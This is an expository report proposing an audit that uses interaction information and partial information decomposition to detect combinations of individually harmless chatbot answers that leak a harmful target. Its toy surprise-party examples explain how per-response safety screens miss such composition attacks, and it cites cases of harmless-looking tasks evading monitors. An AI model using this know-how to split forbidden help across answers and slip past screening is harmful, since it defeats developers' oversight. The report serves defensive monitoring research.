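# Using interaction information to detect harmful combinations of harmless AI answers

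## How harmless answers can add up to harmful help

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, screen the models' answers to keep them from helping anyone do serious harm. Most of this screening checks one answer at a time. But a person can combine several harmless answers to learn something harmful that developers would not have let the model state outright.

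In information theory, the interaction information of two answers is what they reveal together about some third thing, minus what each reveals alone. A positive value means the answers reveal more together than separately. An audit based on this measure would start with a *target*, a fact or ability whose disclosure would be harmful, and a *reader*, the person or model that combines the answers and tries to infer the target. The auditor would then search a model's answers for combinations that tell the reader more about the target than the individual answers add up to. This audit is still a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but nobody seems to have published a working version that joins them.

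### Screening one answer at a time

Per-response screening judges each answer or request without considering the others. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described such systems. According to the overview in *Exstill* (2026), these systems all use a lightweight check on all traffic and a stronger one on whatever the first flags. For example, to guard against biological misuse of GPT-5, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that identifies the topic, then a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response.

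*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system built by Anthropic, which develops Claude. A probe, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity, checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. That classifier reads the answer together with the request that prompted it, whereas Anthropic's earlier system judged them separately. Reading them together cut human testers' successful attacks by more than half. The final system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

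That result slightly supports the idea behind the audit, since a classifier with more context caught more. But a screen of this design still treats answers from different conversations as separate cases, although other monitors do read across conversations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation made up of tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, but whose sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

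In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that safety evaluations usually check only whether a single output is permissible. They propose measuring how much all the answers together change a reader's belief about the forbidden information.

### Uplift

An informative answer may not help a reader who could find the same facts in a library. *Uplift* is how much better the reader does at a harmful task with the answers than with only what was already available. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure it by dividing the performance of people who have the model by the performance of people who have only search engines, documents and other ordinary tools. If 50% of the first group and 10% of the second complete a task, the ratio is 5. If some people can do the task with the model but nobody can without it, the ratio is infinite,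 which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. The ratio should be reported with the raw numbers, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives a ratio of 5.

The baseline is the important part of the definition. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) use the same baseline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation*, where the question is whether access to a model materially improves a non-expert's planning compared with public tools alone.

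The measured benefit of language models to novices depends heavily on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with a limit of up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The core workflow was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without, a difference that was not significant. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so blocking by those classifiers cannot explain the result. The group with models did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps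 tracked.

These two results should not be subtracted from each other. Studies of uplift range from written benchmarks to laboratory work, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their estimates directly. Both trials also used models from 2025, so neither result describes the models of late 2026. Still, the contrast suggests that an audit of answers is likely to be most useful for tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, such as the computer-based problems. Information theory measures how much a text reveals about a target, and for those tasks that should track uplift fairly well. It is a weaker guide when the difficulty lies in manual skill and sterile technique, because a reader can have all the information and still fail.

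### A secret measured in bits

Suppose Maya's friends are planning a surprise party for her at one of four venues. The museum café and the rose garden are on the north bank of the river, and the bowling alley and the boating lake are on the south bank. The café and the alley are indoors, the garden and the lake outdoors. The friends use an AI assistant for the arrangements and have told it not to reveal the venue. Maya uses the same assistant, and in three separate conversations she gets three answers:

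- A: "The cake won't have to cross the river."
- B: "The cake is coming from the shop on the north bank."
- C: "Bring a coat, you'll be outdoors."

No answer names the venue, so a screen that checks each answer for the venue passes them all. Together, the answers rule out every venue except the rose garden. The target T is the venue, and Maya is the reader. We assume that all four venues are equally likely to her before she asks anything, and that the friends were equally likely to use a cake shop on either bank, whatever the venue.

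*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty in T. Its formula is H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), where p(t) is the probability the reader gives to venue t and the sum runs over all the venues. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Four equally likely venues have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. If Maya already gave the rose garden a probability of one half and each of the others one sixth, the entropy would be lower, about 1.79 bits.

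*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an answer reduces entropy, I(T;C) = H(T) − H(T|C), where H(T|C) is the entropy that remains once the reader has C. The remark about the coat narrows the possible venues from four to two, so I(T;C) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Because mutual information is an average, an auditor who looks only at that figure could overlook a rare answer that reveals everything. Suppose Maya asked outright whether the party was in the rose garden. A "yes" would remove all 2 bits of uncertainty, and a "no" only about 0.42. Since "no" is three times as likely, the mutual information is about 0.81 bits.

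Answer A alone gives Maya no information about the venue. She learns that the cake will not cross the river, but she does not know which side it starts from, so all four venues remain equally likely and I(T;A) = 0. Answer B alone does not help her either, because she cannot use the cake shop's location to narrow down the venues until she knows whether the cake will cross the river.

*Conditional mutual information*, I(T;A|B), is the information that answer A adds about T for a reader who already has answer B. It equals H(T|B) − H(T|A,B). Once Maya knows that the cake comes from the north bank, the remark about the river places the party on the north bank too, so I(T;A|B) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A reader who doesn't know where the cake comes from learns nothing about T from the same remark, so nobody can call an answer harmless without assuming something about what its reader already knows.

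By the chain rule, the *joint information* that all three answers give about T, I(T;A,B,C), is what B gives alone, plus what A adds once B is known, plus what C adds once both are known. The total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 bits. This equals the entropy of T, so Maya has no uncertainty left about T.

Conditioning also accounts for the baseline in the definition of uplift. If the invitation has been on Maya's fridge all week, H(T | invitation) is already zero, so the three answers add zero bits. An auditor who left out the invitation would report a 2-bit leak even though the answers provided no uplift.

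### Repeating, adding up and interacting

In the party example, two answers can combine in three different ways. Each row of the table shows two answers and their information about the venue in bits.

| Two answers | One alone | The other alone | Together | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll be outdoors" and "There's no ceiling to hang balloons from" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundancy |
| "You'll be outdoors" and "It's on the north bank" | 1 | 1 | 2 | Accumulation |
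| "The cake won't have to cross the river" and "The cake is coming from the north bank" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy |

*Redundancy* is information that more than one answer gives. Maya learns nothing from the balloons if she already has the coat. Redundancy makes a long list of answers look worse than it is, because an auditor who adds up the separate figures counts the same bit repeatedly.

With *accumulation*, separate pieces of information add up, and the total is exactly the sum of the parts. The combination can still do the full harm. For example, the coat and the north bank together identify the rose garden with no synergy, so a search for only positive interaction information would miss this pair. An audit therefore has to report the joint information as well. Per-response screening has at least some chance of catching the leak, because each answer reveals a measurable part of it.

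*Synergy* is information that the answers give only in combination. It is the worst case for a screen that judges answers singly, since each remark about the cake scores zero however good the screen is. (Vaccaro and colleagues use the same word for something else, a person and a model who together outperform either alone.)

Most real answers will mix the three. Two long explanations of a chemical process may repeat the same introduction and contribute different facts, and one may include a detail that makes sense only to someone who has read the other.

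### The same problem before AI

Governments have long had to deal with unclassified facts that reveal a secret when read together. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship that met the order's ordinary standards for classification and was "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

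The second condition covers more than synergy. "Outdoors" and "on the north bank" would also satisfy it, because neither remark reveals the venue, even though their information about it simply adds up. The first condition matters just as much for an auditor. Under the order's standards, an official has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause, so an unexpected connection between two documents is not enough. In an audit, someone likewise has to name the target before anyone can say that a combination leaks it.

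Privacy researchers have quantified this problem. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) begins with an example of two hospitals in one city that each publish anonymised patient records. Both hospitals follow k-anonymity, a rule that every record must match at least k − 1 others on age, postcode and similar details. An employer who knows Alice's age and postcode, and that she visited both hospitals, finds four records that could be hers in one table and six in the other. Only one diagnosis appears in both sets of records, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis.

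Ganta and colleagues then tried this on two census datasets. From each they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples independently, and compared the lists of possible occupations for each shared person. With k = 5, the comparison revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. For an attacker who accepts a one-in-four chance of being right, the figures rise to more than 60% and about 95%. Each release met its own anonymity rule, but the rule didn't account for the other release. A screen that passes two answers in separate conversations has the same limitation.

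Many weak clues can also add up to harmful help. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 480,189 subscribers without their names. Any one rating is a poor clue to a subscriber's identity, since hundreds of other people usually gave the same film the same score. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that eight ratings with their approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough.

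They also gave the result in bits, which makes it a direct forerunner of the audit. Someone with no outside knowledge has about 19 bits of uncertainty about which record belongs to a given subscriber. For the 32% of people whom two ratings did not single out, about 3 bits remained, roughly the uncertainty among eight equally likely candidates. The outside knowledge could come from public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, which Netflix did not control. An AI developer is in a similar position, because a reader can combine a model's answers with textbooks, search results, or answers from another company's model.

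Cryptographers have built synergy on purpose. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) shows how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. In Shamir's example, a company wants three executives to approve every cheque, so each executive carries one piece of the signing key, and any three pieces together can produce a signature.

The method works because k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. For k = 3, it uses the polynomial q(x) = D + ax + bx², where D is the secret and a and b are random numbers. The pieces are q(1), q(2), q(3) and so on, all calculated modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime.

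If we number Maya's four venues 0 to 3, with the rose garden as 2, and use the prime 5, then a = 3 and b = 1 give the pieces 1, 2 and 0. Someone with all three pieces can solve for the polynomial and find q(0) = 2. Someone with only the first two will find a polynomial that fits for every possible value of the secret, all equally likely, so the four venues are exactly as probable as they were at the start. Any one or two pieces give 0 bits of information about the venue, and all three give 2 bits.

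Secret sharing is an extreme case, because ordinary answers are not random numbers and most will carry some hint of their own. But it shows that an auditor can't assume every dangerous trio contains a dangerous pair, since checking every pair of Shamir's pieces would reveal nothing.

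## Interaction information for two answers

The simplest audit takes answers two at a time. For a target T and two answers A and B, the interaction information is

I(T;A,B) − I(T;A) − I(T;B).

The two remarks about Maya's cake give 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. The value is positive when synergy outweighs redundancy and negative when redundancy outweighs synergy.

### A second form of the definition

The same number can be written as a comparison between the two answers, and that form shows which pairs can have a positive value at all. By the chain rule, I(T;A,B) = I(T;B) + I(T;A|B). Putting this into the definition cancels I(T;B) and leaves

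I(T;A|B) − I(T;A).

This is how much more answer A tells a reader who already has B than a reader who doesn't.

Now consider what T and B together reveal about A. The chain rule splits that quantity in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

I(A;T,B) = I(A;T) + I(A;B|T)

I(A;T,B) = I(A;B) + I(A;T|B)

The two right-hand sides must be equal. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so I(A;T) = I(T;A), and rearranging gives

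I(T;A|B) − I(T;A) = I(A;B|T) − I(A;B).

Here I(A;B) measures how well one answer predicts the other for someone who doesn't know the target, and I(A;B|T) measures the same for someone who does. Interaction information is positive when knowing the target strengthens the link between the answers. Maya can't tell from the cake shop's location whether the cake will cross the river, but she could tell for certain if she also knew which bank the party was on.

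The interaction information is the same whichever of the three variables is the target, but the joint information depends on the target. This is one reason to record both.

### Origins, and a reversed sign

The measure goes back to McGill's *Multivariate information transmission* (1954), a paper on measuring association in tables that classify data by several variables at once. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2012) reports that McGill described it as the gain or loss in the information two variables share once a third is known. Researchers in neuroscience, physics and ecology later arrived at the same formula, often under other names. According to Jakulin and Bratko's survey, *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, Quastler had already published it in biology in 1953, with the opposite sign.

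Co-information, a closely related measure, equals interaction information when the number of variables is even and its negative when the number is odd. Two answers and a target make three variables, so the two measures have opposite signs. An auditor who ranked pairs from highest to lowest by co-information instead of interaction information would put the most repetitive pairs at the top and the most synergistic at the bottom.

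The name a paper uses for interaction information does not reliably indicate whether synergy is positive or negative. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, list "co-information" as another name for interaction information, and synergy is positive in their formula. *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy* (2024) also treats the two names as interchangeable, but synergy is negative in its formula.

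A better way to tell which sign convention a paper uses is to run the exclusive-or example below through its formula or software. A result of +1 means McGill's sign, which this report uses, and −1 means co-information. The order of subtraction also shows the convention, since a formula that starts with I(A;B) and subtracts I(A;B|T) is co-information. The test has to use two answers, because with three answers and a target there are four variables, and the two conventions agree.

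### Four worked cases

The table gives every quantity in bits. "Link" is I(A;B), the information the answers give about each other, and "link given T" is I(A;B|T).

| Case | A alone | B alone | Together | Link | Link given T | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two copies of T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shared bit plus exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
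| Logical AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.189 | +0.189 |

The *exclusive-or* (xor) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let A and B be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let T be A xor B. The four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely and give T the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. A reader who sees only one toss still thinks T is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader who sees both knows T, so the interaction information is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The second form gives 1 − 0 = 1, because the tosses are unrelated until T is known, and then each determines the other. In the cake remarks, one input is whether the cake crosses the river, the other is the bank it starts from, and their xor is the bank the party is on.

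Suppose the two answers are copies, both correctly reporting a single coin toss T. The interaction information is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The answers share 1 bit of information because they always match, but someone who already knows T learns nothing about one answer from the other. The remarks about the coat and the balloons are a pair of this kind.

Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, combine these two cases into a third. Suppose Maya gets two longer answers:

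- "You'll be outdoors, and the cake won't have to cross the river."
- "There's no ceiling to hang balloons from, and the cake is coming from the north bank."

She learns from either answer alone that the party is outdoors, which is 1 bit. From both together she also learns that it is on the north bank, so she has both bits and knows it is in the rose garden. The interaction information is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the 1 bit that both answers repeat cancels the 1 bit of synergy.

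The plain answers "You'll be outdoors" and "It's on the north bank" have the same three figures as the longer answers (1, 1 and 2 bits) but no synergy, so no formula that uses only those figures can distinguish the two pairs. The link given T does differ, at 1 bit for the longer answers and 0 for the plain ones. An auditor should therefore keep both terms of the second form as well as their difference. A link given T doesn't prove synergy, though, because two answers that share a stock phrase have such a link even if the phrase has nothing to do with the target.

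Logical AND is the only one of the four cases where the interaction information isn't a whole number. T is 1 exactly when A and B are both 1. Suppose the party will be on Saturday exactly when Maya's brother and her best friend are both free, and each is independently free with probability one half. The chance of a Saturday party is one in four, so the entropy of T is 0.811 bits. If Maya learns that her brother is busy, she can rule Saturday out. If she learns that he is free, the chance rises to one half and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. On average 0.5 bits remain, so learning about one person gives her 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Learning about both gives her all 0.811 bits, so the interaction information is about 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

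The second form gives the same result. The two people's diaries are unrelated, so I(A;B) = 0. If the party is on Saturday, both people must be free, so neither diary gives any further information about the other. If it isn't, which happens three times in four, at least one of them is busy, so if the brother is free, the friend is not. One diary then gives 0.252 bits about the other, and the average over both cases is 0.75 × 0.252 = 0.189 bits.

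The average can differ from the value for a particular pair of answers. Suppose both people are free in this case. Either answer alone doubles the probability of Saturday, from a quarter to a half, and the two together quadruple it, so the pair gives only as much information as the two answers give separately. The average is positive because of cases where one person is free and the other is busy. Jakulin and Bratko warn that interaction information is an average, and suggest also examining its value for particular outcomes. An auditor who has two actual texts should do the same, because the score is averaged over all the replies the model might have given.

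### When the answers are unreliable

The answers so far have been exact, but real answers are often vague or wrong. In *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, Liu and Li (2026) calculated how errors affect the exclusive-or case. They study hospitals and other organisations that each add random noise to data before publishing it, but the same calculation applies to answers.

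Suppose each input flips with probability q before the reader sees it. A fair coin toss that sometimes flips at random is still a fair coin toss, so each answer alone still reveals nothing. A reader who combines the two will get T wrong only if exactly one of them has flipped, because two flips cancel out. That happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The pair therefore reveals

1 − H_b(2q(1 − q)) bits,

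where H_b(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. For q = 0.1, the combined error rate is 0.18, its entropy is about 0.68, and the pair reveals about 0.32 bits. Since neither answer reveals anything alone, the interaction information is also 0.32. Liu and Li checked the formula against a simulation with 300,000 samples and found close agreement.

Synergy falls quickly as errors become more common. The same formula gives about 0.10 bits when one input in five is wrong, and 0.02 when three in ten are. A single answer that stated T directly and was wrong one time in ten would give 0.53 bits, compared with 0.32 for the pair, because an error in either half of the pair makes the conclusion wrong. Each separate answer scores zero at every level of noise, so making answers vaguer reduces the leak but doesn't help a per-response screen detect it.

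Synergy also occurs in data that wasn't designed to contain it. In a dataset of mushrooms, Jakulin and Bratko found that stalk shape alone gives very little information about whether a mushroom is edible, but is highly informative in combination with the shape of the stalk's root. They point out that a program choosing features one at a time would discard stalk shape before it could use the combination. Per-response screening has the same weakness. The mushroom data don't show how often a language model's answers combine in this way.

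### Which pairs can have a positive score

Because mutual information is never negative, the second form shows that interaction information cannot exceed I(A;B|T). This upper bound is zero if the answers are independent given the target, meaning that someone who knows T learns nothing about one answer from the other. Synergy can therefore outweigh redundancy only if the answers are dependent given the target.

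For example, suppose two friends each tell Maya which bank the party is on, and each is wrong one time in ten, independently of the other. One friend's answer gives 0.53 bits and both together give 0.74, so the second opinion is worth having. But the sum of the separate figures is 1.06, and the interaction information is −0.32. Liu and Li prove the general rule for any number of sources: if they are independent given the target, their joint information never exceeds the sum of their separate contributions. (A remark in the paper's appendix leaves the sign open under the same assumption, but the proof rules out a positive value.)

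This ceiling applies to synergy minus redundancy, the difference that Banerjee and Griffith bound in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015), but not to synergy by itself. Griffith and Koch write that conditional dependence is necessary for synergy, which is too strong if synergy is counted separately. In the AND case, I(A;B|T) is 0.189 bits, but the split that Banerjee and Griffith report as having some consensus is 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.311 bits of redundancy. So if the answers are independent given the target, an auditor can conclude only that the score isn't positive.

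This condition affects how an auditor should generate test answers. The cake shop connects the two cake remarks, and it is a separate fact from the venue. Suppose the auditor tells the model only the venue, asks each question in a fresh conversation, and lets the model invent a new cake shop every time. The answers will then be independent given the venue, and the test cannot produce a positive score, even if the answers would be highly synergistic in real use. To avoid this, the auditor has to keep the cake shop the same across the conversations in one trial and change it between trials.

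A monitor that scores each answer separately and adds up the scores can also miss harm that comes only from the combination. It would give the two cake remarks a total of zero, because each scores zero alone. A naive Bayes classifier works this way, and Jakulin and Bratko note that it assumes its inputs are independent given the thing it predicts.

### A low score does not clear a pair

Some pairs reveal the entire secret and still have negative interaction information. An example from Williams and Beer fits Maya's party if the boating lake closes and leaves three equally likely venues. In one conversation Maya asks whether the party is at the museum café, and in another whether it is at the bowling alley. Truthful replies to both questions always identify the venue, because a "yes" names it and two "no"s leave only the rose garden. Each reply gives 0.918 bits on average, and the two together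 give 1.585 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the venue. The interaction information is about −0.25 bits. It is negative because the replies overlap, since a "yes" to one question implies a "no" to the other.

A score of zero is no more reassuring, because it can come from answers that reveal nothing, from accumulation, or from equal amounts of synergy and redundancy. In an example from Jakulin and Bratko, three variables follow the exclusive-or rule about 77% of the time and all take the same special value the rest of the time. The synergy in the common outcomes offsets the redundancy in the rare ones, so the average is close to zero. Looking at each outcome separately would expose this cancellation, but it would not help with Maya's two longer answers, because Griffith and Koch show that in their version of that case the score is zero for every value of the target.

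An auditor should therefore judge a pair's danger by its joint information, measured against what the reader already had. The interaction information is positive if adding up the single-answer figures would have underestimated the leak, and negative if it would have overestimated it.

### Two answers or three

In the exclusive-or case, a reader needs only two answers, A and B, to infer the target T. The interaction involves three variables, but the third is the target itself. A gives no information about B, and neither answer alone gives any information about T. A screen that checks each pair of answers against the right target would catch them.

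Escaping that screen takes three answers, as with the three pieces of Shamir's secret. Williams and Beer extend exclusive-or to three inputs, so that T is A xor B xor C and depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For Maya, the three answers could be:

- "The cake won't have to cross the river."
- "The cake shop is on the same bank as the balloon shop."
- "The balloon shop is on the north bank."

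Together, the three answers show that the party is on the north bank. If both banks were equally likely at first and Maya knows nothing else about the shops, they remain equally likely when any answer is missing. Each answer alone and each pair therefore gives 0 bits of information about the bank.

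## Measures for three or more answers

A search limited to pairs would miss the trio of remarks about the cake and the two shops. Interaction information has a version for three answers, but its sign no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Auditors who want to score larger sets have to use other measures, each with its own error.

### The next-order formula

For two answers, interaction information is what A tells a reader who has B, minus what A tells a reader who doesn't. The three-answer version repeats that step. It is the interaction information of A and B for a reader who already has C, minus their interaction information for a reader without C. In full, this is

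I(T;A,B,C) − I(T;A,B) − I(T;A,C) − I(T;B,C) + I(T;A) + I(T;B) + I(T;C).

Subtracting the three pairs takes away each answer's own information twice, so the formula adds it back once.

Suppose Maya gets one of these four sets of answers:

- **Parity.** The three remarks about the cake and the two shops. T is the bank the party is on.
- **Copies.** "You'll be outdoors", "There's no ceiling to hang balloons from" and "We'll need a gazebo if it rains". T is whether the party is outdoors.
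- **Exclusive-or with a paraphrase.** "The cake won't have to cross the river", "The cake is coming from the north bank" and "Nobody has to carry the cake over a bridge". T is again the bank.
- **Separate facts.** "It's on the north bank", "You'll be outdoors" and "Keep Saturday free". T is the venue and the day together, with Saturday and Sunday equally likely, so there are eight possibilities and 3 bits of uncertainty.

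The table gives the figures in bits.

| Case | A, B, C alone | AB, AC, BC | All three | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Copies | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Exclusive-or with a paraphrase | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Separate facts | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 |

Williams and Beer use parity and copies to show that the score is no longer interpretable. Parity is pure synergy and three copies are pure redundancy, yet both score +1. The paraphrase case, from Griffith and Koch, contains a bit that no single answer reveals, yet it scores −1. An auditor who ranked trios by this number would rank three ways of saying "outdoors" equal to the most deceptive trio, and would put a real leak at the bottom because the model had repeated itself.

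### Why the sign fails

Williams and Beer explain the failure by tracing each piece of information about the target to the answers, or combinations of answers, that supply it. In the formula, each piece counts +1 for the joint term, −1 for every pair that supplies it, and +1 for every single answer that supplies it.

In the parity case, the bit appears only in the joint term, so it counts as +1. In the copies case, the bit appears in the joint term, all three pair terms and all three single-answer terms, so it also counts as 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. In the paraphrase case, two different pairs reveal the bank and no single answer does, which gives 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The formula therefore adds the most synergistic and the most redundant information together, and subtracts some of the information in between.

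The score is lowest when any two answers are enough but no single answer is. Shamir's secret sharing works this way if the threshold is two pieces instead of three. For Maya's four venues, any two pieces give 2 bits and one piece gives none, so the interaction information of three pieces is 2 − 6 + 0 = −4 bits. The score is strongly negative even though the pieces give information only in combination.

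Information that only one pair of answers supplies adds zero to the score (1 − 1), as does information that only one answer supplies (1 − 2 + 1). The two cake remarks together revealed the bank, and the coat remark revealed the outdoors, so Maya's first three answers score zero even though they identified the rose garden.

### Whole-minus-sum and whole-minus-best-pair

Two simpler subtractions are easier to interpret. *Whole-minus-sum* is the joint information minus what each answer gives alone:

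I(T;A,B,C) − I(T;A) − I(T;B) − I(T;C).

*Whole-minus-best-pair* is the joint information minus that of the most informative pair:

I(T;A,B,C) − max[I(T;A,B), I(T;A,C), I(T;B,C)].

| Case | Whole-minus-sum | Whole-minus-best-pair |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 |
| Copies | −2 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or with a paraphrase | 1 | 0 |
| Separate facts | 0 | 1 |
| The two cake remarks and the coat | 1 | 1 |

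Whole-minus-sum shows whether adding up the single-answer figures would have underestimated the leak. It does not show whether the third answer matters, because the paraphrase case scores the same as parity even though two of its answers would have been enough. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a score of this type as a coarse screen for synergy in groups of AI agents and warns that redundancy can make it negative even when synergy is present.

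Only whole-minus-best-pair shows whether the trio reveals more than any pair. By the chain rule, the joint information minus what A and B give together is I(T;C|A,B), the amount that C adds for a reader who has both. Whole-minus-best-pair is the smallest of the three such amounts, so it can't be negative and is positive only if every answer adds something to the other two. An early draft by Griffith and Koch called this stricter idea, a whole that exceeds its subsets of size n − 1, "holism" and kept "synergy" for a whole that exceeds its single elements.

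However, whole-minus-best-pair also flags plain accumulation. The bank, the outdoors and the day are three separate facts with no synergy, but they score 1 because each is needed. Requiring both measures to be positive does not help either, because the cake remarks and the coat score 1 on both, like parity, although their synergy involves only two answers. The pair figures distinguish the two cases, since they are all 0 for parity and all 1 for the cake and the coat. An auditor should therefore keep all seven mutual informations for a trio, not just the final score.

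In larger sets, a repeated answer can reduce the score to zero even when the combination is harmful. Suppose Maya has the parity trio and a paraphrase of one of its answers. The best three of these four answers already reveal the bank, so the joint information minus that of the best three is zero. Removing paraphrases before scoring avoids this.

As with pairs, the joint information has to be reported alongside both measures, because the three copies score −2 and 0 even though Maya learns from them that the party is outdoors.

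### Splitting the total into parts

Williams and Beer's method of following each piece of information leads to *partial information decomposition*, a family of methods that split the joint information into separate parts. For two answers there are four parts: redundancy R, which either answer supplies; unique information U_A and U_B, which only one of them supplies; and synergy S, which takes both. They have to satisfy three equations:

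I(T;A) = R + U_A

I(T;B) = R + U_B

I(T;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R, which is the interaction information. Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part, usually redundancy, needs a separate definition. The equations then give the other three.

With three answers, there are 18 parts. Each part corresponds to one possible list of the smallest sets of answers that supply the information, and these lists fall into eight kinds. The last two columns show how many times each measure counts a part.

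| Who supplies the information | Number of parts | In interaction information | In whole-minus-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one answer | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Either of two answers | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| One answer, or the other two together | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| One answer only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Any pair | 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Either of two pairs | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| One pair only | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Only all three together | 1 | +1 | +1 |

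The last column follows a rule that *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) derives for any number of answers, with the opposite sign. In the last column, each part's coefficient is 1 minus the number of single answers that supply it. Whole-minus-sum therefore adds every kind of synergy once, ignores parts that exactly one answer supplies, and subtracts redundancy more heavily the more answers repeat it.

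The full decomposition has 4 parts for two answers, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 5 × 10²² for eight. There is only one equation for each non-empty set of answers, so three answers give 7 equations for 18 unknown parts, and four give 15 for 166. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables.

### How much do two answers share?

Williams and Beer define redundancy one target value at a time. For each value t, they calculate how much each answer reduces, on average, the surprise of t, where surprise is log₂ 1/p(t). They take the smallest of these reductions and average it over all values of t. The resulting parts are never negative.

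This method compares only amounts of information and ignores what the information is about. For example, "You'll be outdoors" and "It's on the north bank" each reduce the surprise of the true venue from 2 bits to 1. The smallest reduction is therefore always 1 bit, so the method gives 1 bit of redundancy. Since the two answers together give 2 bits, it must also give 1 bit of synergy. But the answers share no information, because one is about the roof and the other is about the river. Griffith and Koch call this result "palpably strange".

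Other definitions avoid that mistake but make different ones. In *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, Gomes and Figueiredo (2024) examine a definition that Kolchinsky proposed in 2022. It defines redundancy as the most information about T that a signal can carry if someone could produce it by adding noise to either answer. For the outdoors and the north bank, it gives no redundancy and no synergy, as it should. If the boating lake closes, three equally likely venues remain, and the bank and the roof together still identify the venue. Kolchinsky's definition gives 0.918 bits of unique information to each answer and −0.251 bits of synergy, a value that Gomes and Figueiredo describe as "arguably meaningless". For the same probabilities, Williams and Beer's definition gives +0.333 bits of synergy and 0.585 bits of redundancy.

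An auditor could therefore find synergy in two answers under one definition and none under another. The choice of definition may matter less in ordinary cases than in these constructed ones. In *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) calculated synergy for randomly generated distributions under six definitions. Four of the definitions, including Williams and Beer's, had correlations above 0.94 with one another. But a language model's answers may not behave like random distributions, since models repeat themselves a good deal.

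### Proofs that the desired properties conflict

A better definition can't settle everything, because some of the properties people want contradict each other. Matthias and colleagues prove this for three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the target, or listing its components in another order, changes nothing.
- The chain rule holds for the target. Shared information about a target with two components is the shared information about one component, plus the shared information about the other once the first is known.

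The cake example can illustrate their counterexample. Let A be whether the cake crosses the river and B the bank it starts from, each decided by an independent coin toss. The target consists of whether the cake crosses and which bank the party is on. How much information about this target do A and B share?

B gives no information about whether the cake crosses, so A and B share no information about the crossing. Once the crossing is known, A gives no further information about the party's bank, so they share none about the bank either. The total shared information is 0 bits.

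If we start with the party's bank instead, neither answer alone gives any information about it, so again they share nothing. Once the party's bank is known, A states whether the cake crosses, and B implies it. Each supplies the whole bit, so they share 1 bit and the total is 1. The other order gave a total of 0 for the same answers and target.

A definition can have any two of the three properties, but not all three. Williams and Beer's definition has no negative parts and is unaffected by relabelling, so it must break the chain rule.

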